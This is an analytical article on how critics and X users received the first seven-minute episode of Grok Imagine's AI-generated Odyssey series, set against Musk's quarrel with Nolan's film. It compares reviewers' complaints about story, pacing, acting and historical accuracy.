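# How critics and viewers received the first episode of Grok Imagine's Odyssey

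## What Musk promised and what was released

Grok Imagine's *Odyssey* is an AI-generated adaptation, in episodes, of the ancient Greek poem. Grok Imagine is the image and video generator of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), one of Elon Musk's companies. The Grok Imagine account on the social network X posted the first episode, which lasts a little over seven minutes, on 23 October 2026. Three months earlier, Musk had promised a full-length, "historically accurate" film of the poem by the end of the year. Most reviewers and many X users ridiculed the episode, though some people thought its visuals were an advance on earlier AI video.

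People ridiculed the episode for more than one reason. A viewer could dislike it because video models (AI systems that produce moving images, often with sound, from text or still pictures) were not yet good enough in 2026, because its makers had written and edited it badly, or simply because it was Musk's. The distinction matters because a poor script doesn't show what the models can do.

### Nolan's film and the quarrel over its cast

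Homer's *Odyssey*, roughly 2,800 years old, follows Odysseus, king of the island of Ithaca, on his ten-year journey home from the Trojan War, past giants, witches, ghosts and sea monsters. At home, his wife Penelope and son Telemachus hold out against a crowd of suitors who assume he is dead.

Christopher Nolan, the director of *Oppenheimer*, released his film of the poem in July 2026, with Matt Damon, Anne Hathaway, Tom Holland and Robert Pattinson in the cast. He shot it on IMAX 70mm film with real sets and practical effects, on a reported budget of $250 million, according to Digital Camera World's *Elon Musk claims Grok AI will make "historically accurate" Odyssey film* (2026). The shoot covered six countries and employed thousands of people. By 27 October the film had grossed $1.79 billion worldwide, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's Fortune article *Elon Musk promised an AI epic to rival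 Christopher Nolan’s film* (2026). Nolan is also a convenient opponent for an AI company because he describes himself as a technology sceptic. bdnews24's *Grok drops first seven minutes of AI-generated ‘Odyssey’* (2026) quotes him as saying that he had never seen a technology "so completely rejected by the public" as AI.

Musk began criticizing Nolan's film well before anyone could see it. He objected mainly to two casting choices. Lupita Nyong'o, who is Black, plays both Helen of Troy and her sister Clytemnestra, and Elliot Page, who is transgender, plays Sinon, the Greek who in legend talks the Trojans into accepting the wooden horse. Musk called the film woke and said that it "desecrated Homer", a phrase Prada (2026) repeated in the Vice article *The Winning Film of the 'Historically Accurate' Odyssey Contest*. He also accused Nolan of choosing actors to satisfy the inclusion standards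 of the Academy, which awards the Oscars, according to Фильм Про's *Илон Маск показал первые семь минут нейрослопа «Одиссеи»*. Il Post's *L'Odissea di Musk non convince nemmeno il suo chatbot* (2026) reports that he even called Nolan racist against white people.

This background helps explain the phrase "historically accurate", which is otherwise unclear because the *Odyssey* is myth, not history. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk says Grok is making a 'historically accurate' AI Odyssey movie* (2026) took Musk to mean fidelity to Homer's descriptions and to the ancient Greek setting. Il Post interpreted him more narrowly, as caring about accuracy in the casting, and every character in the Grok episode is white. Musk's apparent enjoyment of *Troy*, the 2004 Hollywood film, gives the narrower interpretation some support. Digital Camera World found it puzzling that someone who insists on fidelity to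 the sources would like a film that leaves out the gods altogether. Still, Musk did write "true to the art of Homer", so viewers were entitled to judge the episode on its swords, clothes and plot as well as its casting.

### From a trailer to a promise

The idea of an AI-made Homer adaptation predates Nolan's release. In June 2026 Musk shared a trailer for the *Iliad*, Homer's poem about the Trojan War, with battle scenes, towering city walls, Achilles leading his troops and the building of the wooden horse. Heavy Pulp, which some press reports call a digital artist and others a creative studio, had made it with Grok Imagine Video 1.5, then the newest version of the generator. "Want to make a full movie?" Musk asked publicly, according to Indian Television's *Elon Musk’s xAI-generated Iliad trailer takes a swipe at Nolan’s Odyssey*.

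The promise came a month later, out of an exchange about a different film. On the evening of Tuesday 21 July, American time, with Nolan's *Odyssey* just past an opening weekend worth more than $300 million, an X user suggested that Musk give Mel Gibson $100 million to direct a rival version. "I'm down," Musk replied. Ten minutes later he had a cheaper plan, as Gizmodo's *@Grok, Can All the Money in the World Buy Good Taste?* (2026) reconstructed the evening. "Before this year ends," he wrote, Grok Imagine would make "a full-length movie" of the poem, "historically accurate and true to the art of Homer". (News pages that embed the post date it 22 July, presumably because of the time difference.)

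The post linked to a three-minute clip, also by Heavy Pulp. The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Aims For 'Historically Accurate' AI-Generated Odyssey Movie* describes an Odysseus in gold armour on a beach, with a fleet at anchor behind him. The clip was a demonstration, not part of the promised film, but it was all anyone had to judge the project by, and it did not help the project's reputation. In one close-up, Odysseus seems to be wearing an orange foam earplug. In Homer, the crew plug their ears with beeswax to block out the Sirens, while Odysseus leaves his own ears open and has his men tie him to the mast so that he can listen.

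Digital Camera World also listed a medieval-looking sword, Roman-style helmets and water that runs over Odysseus's back against the movement of the sea. Gizmodo pointed to the rowers behind him, whose hands are not on the oars and whose oars are not in the water. Someone who knew the period could have spotted the sword and asked for another one. The rowers look more like a failure of the model, although an editor could have cut the shot.

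Scott Derrickson, the director of *Doctor Strange*, soon told Musk on X that he understood nothing about cinema. Tom's Guide urged caution because a feature needs a screenplay, voices, music, editing and characters who stay the same across thousands of shots, and Musk's company had not publicly shown a system that could make one.

On 17 August, before the company released anything of its own, X opened a contest for *Odyssey* scenes made with Grok Imagine. The prizes were $100,000, $50,000 and $25,000, a total of $175,000 that Hutchinson (2026) reported for the trade site Social Media Today in *X offers $175K for Grok-generated versions of The Odyssey*. The winners were public by mid-September and also got bad press. Landymore (2026) wrote in *The Winner of Elon Musk's AI "Odyssey" Contest Will Make You Laugh* that they all looked terrible, and TechRadar's *Grok Imagine just awarded $100k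 to a filmmaker for creating The Odyssey* singled out a Cyclops with three eyes. The $100,000 film is separate from the October episode, though the two are easy to confuse. The company did not mention the contest when it announced the episode.

### The release of 23 October

The post of Friday 23 October read, "Watch Episode 1 of our Odyssey series made with Grok Imagine." It offered a full explanation of how the team had made the episode if people asked in the comments, and described the work as a "creative collaboration" with Wonder Studios and the director Dev Walker. Loupia (2026), in *Grok dévoile les 7 premières minutes de son Odyssée* for the French technology site Clubic, noted that Musk shared the episode from his own account. Wonder Studios wrote in its own announcement, "Homer didn't have Grok. We do," a line that Hawking (2026) quoted against the studio in *Elon Musk's AI-Generated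 'Odyssey' Is Here to Save Western Civilization*.

The full-length movie promised in July had become a series, and nobody explained the change. The company didn't say how many episodes there would be or when the next ones would come out, and neither SpaceXAI nor Wonder Studios answered Quiroz-Gutierrez's request for comment. TechCrunch and Clubic wrote of the "first seven minutes", as though the rest of a film were coming. Hawking treated the label "Episode 1" as a retreat, while Фильм Про judged that Musk had partly kept his promise. The post's wording doesn't settle which reading is right. A 90-minute film would take about thirteen seven-minute episodes, and ten weeks of the year remained on 23 October.

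The filmmaker Justin Hackney and the entrepreneur Xavier Collins founded Wonder Studios in 2025, aiming to make it the AI equivalent of A24, the American independent studio behind *Moonlight* and *Everything Everywhere All at Once*. On its website, the studio reports more than $15 million in funding, some of it from unnamed individuals at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its first series was *Beyond the Loop*, a four-part YouTube anthology about consciousness, memory and human connection. A different creator or team made each ten-minute part with tools from the AI companies ElevenLabs, fal, Freepik and Kling AI, according to World Screen's *Wonder Studios Begins AI-Driven Anthology Rollout*.

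Blackbird's *Wonder Studios co-founders Xavier Collins and Justin Hackney*, a profile by a venture capital firm that has invested in the studio, credits the anthology with more than one and a half million views. It also lists work for the BBC and Sky and a music video for the singer Lewis Capaldi, made with Google DeepMind, YouTube and Universal Music Group. An investor has reason to flatter the studio, but the list of clients is concrete. Walker is a filmmaker who specialises in AI. The company had therefore given its generator to experienced people, whatever went wrong with the episode.

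### What happens in the seven minutes

Reviewers mention the scenes in different orders, so the order here is approximate. A narrator with a British accent gives the backstory. Odysseus, at home on Ithaca, does not want to go to war and bangs a table in anger. Penelope calls him "my love" and tells him that he must go. Someone threatens the infant Telemachus, presumably a version of the old story in which Odysseus feigns madness to escape the war and a Greek envoy exposes him by laying the baby in front of his plough. Penelope begins to weave.

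The episode then shows ships carrying many bearded men, one of whom, the joker of the company, is sick over the side. The Greeks shout "vengeance!", and shots of Telemachus learning to fight at home alternate with shots of the real fighting abroad. The characters speak modern English throughout.

Hardly any of this is the story Homer tells. His poem opens about ten years after the fall of Troy, with Odysseus still missing, and the tale of the feigned madness comes from other ancient sources. Penelope does weave in Homer, but much later, to put off the suitors. She has promised to choose one of them when the cloth is finished, and every night she unpicks the day's work. The episode was in effect a prologue, and anyone hoping for the Cyclops or the Sirens would have to wait for a later one. The software's limits didn't force this choice, since Heavy Pulp had already put Sirens on screen in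 July.

### "AI slop" and the course of the coverage

Nearly everything written about the episode uses the term "AI slop", a dismissive name for AI-generated material that the speaker thinks is low in quality or made without care. The term quickly spread into other languages. Il Post used *sbobba AI*, roughly "AI swill", and the Russian headline at Фильм Про used *neiroslop*. In July, Gizmodo tried to describe what slop is like to watch, and pointed to many small wrong details, such as those idle rowers, that the brain registers before the viewer can identify any of them.

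That account is about images. Others use "slop" to mean a lack of effort or purpose, which a film could suffer from even if its images had no errors. When a critic calls the episode "slop", readers can't tell from the word alone whether the critic means a technical fault, a lazy script or just that it was made with AI.

The main coverage lasted about two weeks. TechCrunch published a comparatively mild piece by Anthony Ha on Sunday 25 October. Forbes, Gizmodo, Clubic and Euronews followed on Monday, with Euronews quoting online mockery in its headline, *'Pure garbage'* (2026). The Guardian, Fortune and Il Post published theirs on the 27th. By the 28th, the Danish tabloid B.T. had run a round-up of the British reviews, *Anmelderne slagter Elon Musks AI-udgave af Odysseen*, in which Hartung (2026) reported no stars from The Telegraph and one from The Guardian. TechRadar's opinion piece of 2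 November, *Elon Musk's answer to Christopher Nolan's Odyssey*, revisited what its author called the project's "ugly origin" in the casting dispute. The last substantial review, Caldon's *A road to nowhere* (2026), appeared on 9 November in The Boar, the University of Warwick's student newspaper, and still covered only a single seven-minute short.

By early December 2026, there were no reports of a second episode or the full film. Musk's end-of-year deadline was still a little under four weeks away.

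## What the published reviews said

In the British press, Peter Bradshaw of The Guardian gave the episode one star out of five, and The Telegraph's reviewer gave it none. According to the Russian news report Lenta.ru's *Критики разгромили снятую Илоном Маском назло Нолану «Одиссею»* (2026), Bradshaw thought it was as meaningless as the shapes on a laptop's screensaver, and the dullest and most pointless possible reply to Christopher Nolan's film. The Telegraph's reviewer was more disgusted than bored, and wrote of eyes twitching at the film's slapdash ugliness. This account relies on Danish and Russian reports of both reviews, so it conveys their meaning more reliably than their exact wording.

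Bradshaw also concluded that the film's value, if it has any, is to underline that nobody thinks AI has artistic value, only economic value. Hartung translated this conclusion for Danish readers. Seven minutes of film can't support a verdict on a whole technology, and Bradshaw could have ended a review of a much better AI film with the same sentence.

News outlets relayed other verdicts with little or none of the reasoning behind them. In Lenta.ru's translation, Erik Kain of Forbes called the episode absolute trash that smells bad. *Musks AI-genererede serie baseret på "Odysseen" får kritik af anmeldere* (2026), a story in B.T. from the Danish news agency Ritzau, lists Rolling Stone among the unimpressed but gives no further detail. Ritzau also mistook Rolling Stone for a fashion magazine, so its details need some caution. The agency quoted Euronews at more length as saying that the film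 was exactly what one would expect, with odd movements and an incoherent story, and that it was airbrushed, white and completely soulless.

David Mouriquand's Euronews article, *'Pure garbage': Elon Musk’s AI-generated 'The Odyssey' clip ridiculed online* (2026), calls the film an "AI slop clip" in its summary. TechRadar also used "AI slop" in a headline. In *纯垃圾”“毫无品味”，马斯克的AI电影被喷爆了* (2026), the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) attributes the "pure garbage" quotation in the Euronews headline to Fred Lambert, the editor of the electric-vehicle site Electrek. Hawking's Gizmodo review is as harsh as any but uses neither phrase.

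Four reviewers argued their case in more detail: Hawking; Caldon, the student critic of The Boar; Anthony Ha, writing for TechCrunch; and Alexander, a Belgian blogger. Phoenix (凤凰网, 2026) summarised Ha's review almost point by point in *Grok发布AI《奥德赛》七分钟短片，外媒称缺乏艺术性*. Alexander's *Musks Odyssee is 7 minuten AI-slop waar Homerus van zou vloeken* (2026; "Musk's Odyssey is 7 minutes of AI slop that would make Homer swear") appeared on a blog, which has less standing than The Guardian, but it is the most detailed of the four and includes a count of the ships.

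### A story in hints

Hawking mainly objected that the film consists of portentous shots that "allude to a story rather than try to actually tell it". In his examples, Odysseus hits a table because he is angry, and the Greeks shout because they want vengeance. Each shot shows how one character feels, and then the film moves on to another.

The quarrel between Odysseus and Penelope should have been an exception. He doesn't want to go to war, she tells him he must, and a writer could get several minutes out of how she persuades him. Hawking found only the two positions to report, though he suspected that Penelope takes hers because she is a "dutiful tradwife", a wife modelled on an idealised domestic past. He also thought the film cuts between the boy Telemachus at practice and the men at war because the makers took their audience for fools. He was guessing at their motives, and plenty of good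 films set a child's game beside the real thing, but the guess fits the rest of his complaint because the contrast is obvious at once and the film does nothing more with it.

Alexander found the plot hard to follow because only Odysseus is named. The episode jumps from army camps to battles, and from a baby on a muddy field to an older Telemachus learning to fight. Penelope hands Odysseus a small wooden horse for their son, presumably a reference to the Trojan Horse. Viewers who know the legend will recognize it, but Alexander wrote that those who don't spend seven minutes looking at bearded men in brown tunics and guessing who is who.

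Ha's first problem was with the narrator, whose spoken backstory seemed to him to go on forever. The characters who followed were one bearded face after another. Within the first three and a half minutes, before the film was half over, he was listlessly checking how much remained. Nolan's film had held his attention for nearly three hours, but he found it hard to imagine caring about another seven minutes of the Grok version, let alone a feature, as 凤凰网 reported. He lost interest even though he liked the pictures more than he had expected to.

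Hawking compared the film to an overlong video game introduction, the kind a player skips halfway through the first viewing and then installs a mod (an alteration made by players) to avoid seeing again. Ha made a similar comparison, according to 凤凰网, saying that anyone who met these lines in a game would skip them. The comparison is apt because players may accept a solemn voice and a lot of backstory when they are about to do something, but this film's viewers have no game to play afterwards.

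Hawking also likened the film to a trailer, as did Alexander, who called it a seven-minute amateur trailer presented as a film. The shots in a trailer also allude to a story, but they come from scenes that viewers can watch in the full film.

The film struck people as both endless and hurried. Alexander complained that it cuts constantly, as if the director didn't know that a shot can last longer than three seconds, and that it zooms in on everything, whether or not it deserves it. Wired's reviewer found the narrative rhythm confused, according to 凤凰网, while Caldon found a "complete absence of pacing". Bradley Russell, in GamesRadar+'s *Christopher Nolan can rest easy*, thought the battle scene might put viewers to sleep.

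These complaints are compatible because a film can cut quickly while its story barely moves. The picture can change every three seconds without advancing the story if each new shot shows a similar angry, bearded man. Ha thought the film had no room to breathe and no forward motion. Adding more shots would have left even less room to breathe without moving the story forward.

Alexander offered another explanation for the quick cutting. The makers may have wanted to move on from each picture before viewers could find more mistakes in it. If so, some of the restlessness comes from weak images. This is only a guess, and it doesn't explain the long narration or the missing names.

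None of these reviewers objected to backstory as such. In the makers' defence, a first episode has to explain the war before anyone can sail home from it, and some patience is reasonable, but a prologue can still contain a scene. If the episode's threatened infant refers to the old story of the baby and the plough, the makers already had a suspenseful scene to work with, but Alexander took from it only a baby on a muddy field.

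### Stiff lines and still faces

Ha criticized the lines, saying that every bearded character shouts something wooden. He joked that they made Nolan's dialogue sound like Shakespeare, which is also a dig at Nolan. GamesRadar+'s Russell criticized the delivery, which he called stilted. Caldon found the speech "over-enunciated" and emotionless.

The characters pronounce every syllable so clearly that they seem to be reading an announcement, whereas people in a quarrel swallow words, trail off and start again. This may sound like a minor complaint, since audiences more often grumble that they can't make out what actors are saying, particularly in Nolan's films. But a good actor can sometimes rescue a stiff line by delivering it casually, and these characters never do.

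The complaint about dialogue covers both the writing and the delivery. The software isn't to blame for the writing, because a competent writer could have replaced the lines in an afternoon without touching it. It's harder to say whether the makers or the software are to blame for the delivery, because a listener can't tell whether the makers tried to get a more natural reading and couldn't, or just didn't try.

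Alexander wrote that the first thing one notices about Musk's *Odyssey* is how polite everyone is. While one character talks, the others stand rigid, gaze into the distance and wait for their cue, without interrupting or moving an eyebrow. Alexander took this as an unintended argument that AI won't replace Hollywood tomorrow, and later added that there is little to say about the acting because nobody acts.

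Much of screen acting is listening. When Penelope tells her husband that he must go to war, the drama is in his face as much as in her words, and half of it is lost if he waits blankly for his turn to speak. This is also relevant to Ha's complaint that he had no reason to care about anyone on screen, because viewers learn how much news matters partly by watching how the people who hear it react.

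Caldon called the characters "dull-eyed mannequins" and said that they all move weirdly or stay a little too still. He wrote that sometimes a single facial feature stays fixed while everything around it moves, which he found frightening. Russell used the word "uncanny", the usual term for the unease people feel at a figure that is almost human. Mouriquand's phrase "odd movements" probably refers to the same problem. It may also have made the eyes of The Telegraph's reviewer twitch, though the reports of that review don't give the cause.

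An editor can work around a frozen bystander by cutting to someone else, but a cheek that stays still while the mouth moves spoils the shot the editor would want to use. The frozen bystander suggests that nobody on the production asked for reactions or chose shots that had them, although the model may also have been bad at producing them. The still cheek looks much more like a failure of the images themselves.

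After listing the episode's faults, Caldon called them almost irrelevant. "Nobody made it," he wrote, "so what's there to discuss?" He had also found faults in Nolan's film. He didn't much enjoy Robert Pattinson's performance, and he thought the film was over-edited and its moral centre weirdly Christian. But because people had put those faults there, he could argue about them with friends, and he enjoyed doing so. He argued that an AI film is only ever its prompt (the user's written instruction to the model) made literal, and that it offers nothing to interpret because it contains no intention.

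The problem with Caldon's argument is that people did make the episode. A director and a studio put their names to it, and somebody decided to start before the Trojan War, use a narrator and name only one character. Pacing, which Caldon lists as a fault, comes largely from decisions of that kind. Hawking also easily found something to interpret, as his remarks about Penelope show. Caldon's argument would be stronger against a film that somebody had produced with one prompt and posted unedited. Alexander's joke that Musk had brought only a prompt to his fight with Nolan relied on the same idea, but Alexander immediately conceded that other people had done the creating.

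### Faces, ships and the space between them

Ha (the parade of beards) and Alexander (the guessing game) both complained that the men are hard to tell apart. Neither faulted the film's character consistency, meaning how far a character keeps the same face, body and clothes throughout. AI video is best known for failing at this, with one man's face changing from shot to shot. Soldiers have always been hard to tell apart in films with large casts of them, and directors deal with this by giving each man a name, a distinctive coat or something to do. The episode does some of this with its seasick joker, whom Hawking recognised at once as the obligatory overconfident one.

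Alexander also criticised the colours, describing brown tunics on brown floors under a brown sky, and compared the weather in this Greece to a Scandinavian November. In Alexander's account, there is mud everywhere, even on the men's faces, though the women's and children's faces are clean. Under the mud, the skin is too smooth and the teeth are too white for the period. Mouriquand also thought the characters looked retouched. In a news article for Fortune, not a review, Quiroz-Gutierrez listed "plastic character models" and jarring transitions between scenes among the things that drew ridicule.

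Wired's reviewer and Alexander seem to disagree about the lip sync. Wired complained that faces and dialogue are out of step, according to 凤凰网, citing a report in the Chinese-language newspaper Sing Tao Daily. Alexander thought the makers had cleverly avoided the problem by showing the back of somebody's head during much of the dialogue, but called this "a trick, not direction".

Both can be right, since a film may hide some mouths and show others. Directors who work with live actors also film over the speaker's shoulder in almost every conversation, but they usually do it to show the listener's face. If the listeners in this film are staring into space, as Alexander reported, the viewer sees neither the speaker's mouth nor a reaction from the listener, and one fault makes the other more noticeable.

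Wired's reviewer and Caldon both found the geography confused. Critics use that word for the viewer's sense of where people and places are in relation to one another, such as how far the camp is from the walls. Neither reviewer gave an example, and Wired's could conceivably have meant the map of Greece. They may have meant something like the jumps between camps, battles and home that Alexander described. Directors normally prevent this kind of confusion by showing the whole place in a wide shot before the close-ups, but Hawking thought the episode's wide shots were "a bit ropey", British slang for not very good.

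Alexander's best examples of bad images are also wide shots, set at sea. A row of ships moves forward side by side like toy boats, though the oars don't move. Elsewhere, a sail flaps to the left while the water streams to the right. Alexander put this down to an underwater feeling peculiar to AI video, in which everything drifts a little and nothing pushes against anything else.

Heavy Pulp's July clip had the same idle oars and wrongly moving water. Because idle oars appeared in two separate productions made three months apart with the same generator, the generator is a more likely cause than one careless editor, though an editor could have cut the shots in either case.

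### What the reviewers liked

Ha had expected the film to be uglier. It impressed him more than the other AI videos Musk had recently posted, and he wrote that at moments a viewer who didn't know better might have believed that real actors were sailing on a real sea. He conceded that individual shots simulate reality reasonably well, according to 凤凰网.

The first two compliments are modest, because Ha was comparing the film with low expectations and with Musk's other posts, which also seem easy to beat. The third is stronger, because he compared those moments with live-action film. But Ha knew they weren't live action, so he was guessing what a less informed viewer would think.

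Ha, who praised the sea, and Alexander, who wrote of toy boats, were probably thinking of different shots. Ha described people on board a ship, which suggests that the camera was fairly close. Alexander described a fleet, where dozens of oars and several hulls have to look right at once. Hawking's remark about the wide shots supports this explanation. If so, the film's scenes at sea are convincing only when the shot covers about one boat or less.

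Hawking conceded, "in fairness", that the landscapes look realistic, that the baby is "only vaguely terrifying", and that everyone has the right number of fingers, to which he added "Great!" Most of these concessions are backhanded. For years, people usually spotted AI images by checking the fingers, because the models kept drawing hands with six of them or with two fused together. A reviewer who looked for that mistake in October 2026 didn't find it. Alexander still joked about it when there were more ships than expected, remarking that AI does sometimes add a finger or an arm too many.

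Hawking also made a more general concession, this one apparently sincere. He wrote that the footage shows how far AI video has come since its hilarious early days only a couple of years ago. But he immediately added that there is a "world of difference" between something that looks roughly cinematic and something worth watching.

Ha made almost the same distinction. He praised the film's better shots but found it lacking in artistry, inspiration and a human touch. The pictures didn't soften either man's overall verdict, because Hawking and Ha were asking whether they would watch any more of it, and a good landscape doesn't count for much for that question. A software reviewer might instead have averaged a good mark for the landscapes with a poor one for the story.

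Only some reviewers made concessions. Russell offered none. Eric Hal Schwartz called the episode a spectacular failure and an argument for leaving films to people who care about telling stories. His TechRadar opinion piece, *Elon Musk tried to prove Grok could beat Christopher Nolan*, was published on 2 November and has appeared under more than one headline. Caldon did call the film "pure image", but he meant it as an accusation.

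### How the film did on historical accuracy

The blogger Alexander judged the episode against Musk's promise of historical accuracy and concluded that it had none. Alexander gives a list of objections, some much stronger than others.

The ships are the clearest anachronism because their shape is distinctive. Alexander recognised them as Viking ships, with round shields along the rail and a snake at the prow, but the story is set in the Bronze Age, some two thousand years before the Vikings. The swords look medieval. The shields look like iron, and at one point a bronze sword clangs against one of them, which Alexander thought was enough to give an archaeologist a heart attack. Because the shields are generated images, only their colour suggests iron, and colour may mislead in a film this grey.

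Other objections are weaker. Alexander counted eighteen ships where Odysseus should have twelve, but rightly dismissed the discrepancy, since the Greek fleet in the *Iliad* has more than a thousand ships and the extra six could belong to someone else. Alexander thought Penelope's gold earring, with its little chain, looked as if it came from a jeweller on the Meir, Antwerp's main shopping street. Archaeologists have found plenty of gold jewellery from Bronze Age Greece, so only the style is in question. Odysseus has a grey beard at about thirty-five, but some men do go grey by that age. Alexander also missed the sun and white marble that one expects of Greece, but the white temples most people picture were built many centuries after the Trojan War.

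Alexander admitted that these were details, but Musk had quarrelled with Nolan over details. Somebody could also have looked most of them up. The July clip had already drawn complaints about its sword and helmets, so anyone working on the October film had three months' warning that people would check the weapons.

The complaint about language needs more care. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that the modern English dialogue undercut Musk's claims of authenticity, and Alexander also began the list of errors with the fact that the characters speak English. Taken by itself this is a poor objection. A film for an English-speaking public has to be in some English or other, Nolan's included, and even Homer's own Greek would be several centuries too late for the people in the story. What a viewer can fairly ask is that the English be consistent, and here Alexander had a real fault to report: the British accents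 change region from one scene to the next. (So the film does have a consistency problem, in the voices.)

Ha also noticed the narrator's British accent, which reminded him of fantasy video games and the ordinary Hollywood epics of the past 25 years. Audiences have learned from those films to expect people in the ancient world to sound vaguely British, and the makers followed that convention, as they apparently did with the mud and the brown tunics. The result looks and sounds like other films about the past, although Musk had promised to show the past itself.

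On casting, Ha said that he couldn't judge the historical accuracy but that everyone's skin seemed to be a colour Musk would approve of, according to 凤凰网. Mouriquand listed "white" among the film's faults without further comment. Schwartz, at TechRadar, called the argument behind the casting historically and textually incoherent. If "historically accurate" was mainly about who plays whom, the film gave Musk what he had asked for. None of these reviewers counted that in its favour, and judging by Alexander's list of ships and swords, the makers seem to have checked little else.

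Musk had also promised fidelity to Homer. Alexander pointed out that the Grok Imagine film shows the Greeks landing at Troy, whereas Nolan's opens where Homer's poem does, with the suitors already in Odysseus's house. So Nolan, whom Musk accused of desecrating Homer, began closer to the poem. Caldon, who admired Nolan's film, agreed that it departs from the poem in major ways, though. But Caldon didn't think Nolan was aiming for fidelity, and Nolan had not promised it in the terms Musk used.

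Alexander also doubted whether the promise made sense, because Musk wanted a factually accurate film of a story that was never factual. The poem has a one-eyed giant, sorceresses and singing women who kill sailors, and its author was probably a series of travelling storytellers rather than one man. That is a good criticism of the slogan, but it doesn't excuse the ships. A film about giants can still show Bronze Age ships, and a maker who advertises accuracy should get at least that right.

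### Which reviewers named which faults

The most widely shared complaints were about story and pacing. They came from Ha at TechCrunch, Hawking at Gizmodo, Caldon at The Boar, Mouriquand at Euronews, the blogger Alexander, Russell at GamesRadar+ and the reviewer at Wired. Ha's complaints are taken from 凤凰网's 26 October summary of his review, Wired's from a round-up that 凤凰网 carried the next day, and Mouriquand's from B.T.

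| Fault | Who named it |
|---|---|
| Long narration | Ha |
| No coherent or developed story | Hawking, Caldon, Alexander, Mouriquand |
| Poor pacing, dull action or restless cutting | Ha, Wired, Caldon, Alexander, GamesRadar+ |
| Stiff lines or delivery | Ha, Caldon, GamesRadar+ |
| Still faces, uncanny figures or odd movement | Caldon, Alexander, GamesRadar+, Mouriquand |
| Characters hard to tell apart | Ha, Alexander |
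| Lip sync poor or hidden | Wired, Alexander |
| Confused geography | Wired, Caldon |
| Weak wide shots | Hawking, Alexander |
| Retouched look | Alexander, Mouriquand |
| Wrong ships, weapons or accents for the period | Alexander |

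## What users wrote online

Most commenters on Grok Imagine's release post called the episode AI slop or total trash, according to *„Odyseja” Elona Muska tworzona przez AI jest tak zła* (2026), an article in the Polish computer magazine PC Format. The post had offered commenters a breakdown of how the team made the episode.

Six news reports from the United States, Europe and Asia together quote or link to about fifteen remarks, nearly all from X. Most of the remarks are a sentence or two long.

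### Who called it "pure garbage"

The Euronews summary says that many people called the clip "garbage". The fuller phrase in the headline, "pure garbage", comes from Fred Lambert of Electrek, if a report on 凤凰网 is right. According to the same report, Lambert also said that Musk has no taste, but it doesn't say where he made the remark. 凤凰网 took the report from 中国侨网, a news site for overseas Chinese, which had compiled it from Sing Tao Daily.

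The attribution is probably still right, because the wording matches and Lambert's name is unlikely to be there by accident. Lambert has written about Tesla, Musk's car company, for years, often critically. So the phrase Euronews chose to sum up the public's ridicule seems to come from an editor whose job is to cover Musk's businesses.

Anonymous users wrote much the same thing. The Korean news site Insight's *일론 머스크가 만든 AI 영화 ‘오디세이’ 베일 벗었다* (2026) translated the most upvoted reply as, roughly, "wow, complete garbage, as expected". A headline at the Chongqing news site 华龙网, *马斯克拍AI短剧被群嘲* (2026), quotes a highly liked comment that called the episode thoroughly rotten. In Greece, Amprazis's *Πανωλεθρία για την «Οδύσσεια» του Elon Musk με AI* (2026) linked to a post by an account named AxEasy and reported that several users called the episode trash.

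These could be three posts or one post in three translations. It is also unclear which replies Insight read. Insight placed the top comment under Musk's post and credited him with releasing the film, but the Grok Imagine account released it and Musk shared it. None of these short verdicts gives a reason, and the words "as expected" suggest that the writer of the Korean site's example had expected to dislike the film.

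### What people complained about

Some users did give reasons. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in Fortune that an account called WolfgangSmythe said it was still clear that AI had made the video. The word "still" suggests that the user was judging the film by whether a viewer could mistake it for an ordinary one. That standard is demanding, and arguably the wrong one for a film whose makers said in the release post that they had used Grok Imagine. But Musk had presented the film as a rival to Nolan's, so viewers had reason to compare the two.

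Another user found it very annoying that the voices, gestures and facial expressions failed to convey emotion as good acting would, according to Insight. Several reviewers had the same complaint about faces and delivery. A third reply at Insight called the film a soulless sham with no thought or depth behind it.

JRGhaddar made the most technical observation and thought that the hard cuts made it more obvious where the makers had used different prompts. A hard cut is a direct change from one shot to the next, with no fade or other transition. Most cuts in ordinary films are also hard cuts, but audiences hardly notice them because the light, faces and movement carry over between shots. JRGhaddar presumably noticed something that didn't carry over in the episode.

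A signed review in The Telegraph gives a possible example. In Insight's translation, the reviewer complained that Penelope's face changes completely from scene to scene. Neither Ha nor Alexander had reported this failure of character consistency. If Penelope looks like a different woman after a cut, a viewer will naturally suspect that the makers started again with a new prompt.

The Polish outlet PC Format also thought the prompting showed, but said the episode looked as if an amateur had given Grok one long prompt describing a seven-minute scene. JRGhaddar had seen joins between many prompts. Both were guessing from the finished film, but JRGhaddar's guess is better because it at least accounts for the visible breaks.

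Users challenged Musk's promise of historical accuracy. "It supposed to be historically correct. Why are they talking in English?" one wrote, in a post that Quiroz-Gutierrez took as a joke. On a discussion forum outside X, people asked whether Musk thought giants and gods were historically accurate.

Amprazis also brought up the English dialogue and said the episode deals with events from the *Iliad*, not the *Odyssey*. But most of those events aren't in the *Iliad* either, since it begins in the tenth year of the war, long after Odysseus has left home.

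The complaint about money appears in a Euronews summary, which quotes an unnamed critic calling the film an "utter waste of time and money like most of Musk Inc." The quote includes no figure, and the film may well have been cheap by industry standards, since Grok Imagine's account later said that three to five people make the episodes. The phrase "like most of Musk Inc." suggests that the critic had more than the film in mind, because someone who thinks most of Musk's companies waste money could say this without seeing the episode.

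Several users would have preferred a film made by people. An account named chicagoborndude said the film would have been better if somebody had made it the old-fashioned way, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. According to 凤凰网, a supporter of live-action film wrote that, judging by the finished product, AI can never replace the talents of actors, writers, directors and editors.

The first of these two claims is modest and probably true. Real actors would have reacted to one another, and an actress playing Penelope would have looked like the same person throughout. The second is a prediction about all future AI, and one bad film is poor evidence for it. The episode also had a director, which makes it an odd example of AI replacing directors.

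The best of the quoted replies criticized the script. According to Insight, the user called the film clear proof of how badly people undervalue writers and their art. The user found the script flat and clichéd, and wrote that there has to be something beneath a pretty surface. Hawking and Ha came to nearly the same view in their reviews. Unlike the complaint about actors, this one could be addressed without giving up AI video, because a studio could hire a good screenwriter and still generate every image.

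### The kinder posts

Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in Fortune that some users thought the project was a good step forward for AI video despite its faults. The article's example is a post from the account MMGeneralists, which said there was a lot of room for growth and added that "the good news is there will be growth". The post is optimistic about the technology but not especially kind to the episode, since it begins with how much there was to improve.

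凤凰网 seems to offer stronger support. It says that quite a few online comments rated the images above those in Musk's earlier AI videos, and that some of the sailing shots could pass for real. If many ordinary viewers independently said so, that would be decent evidence that the images had improved.

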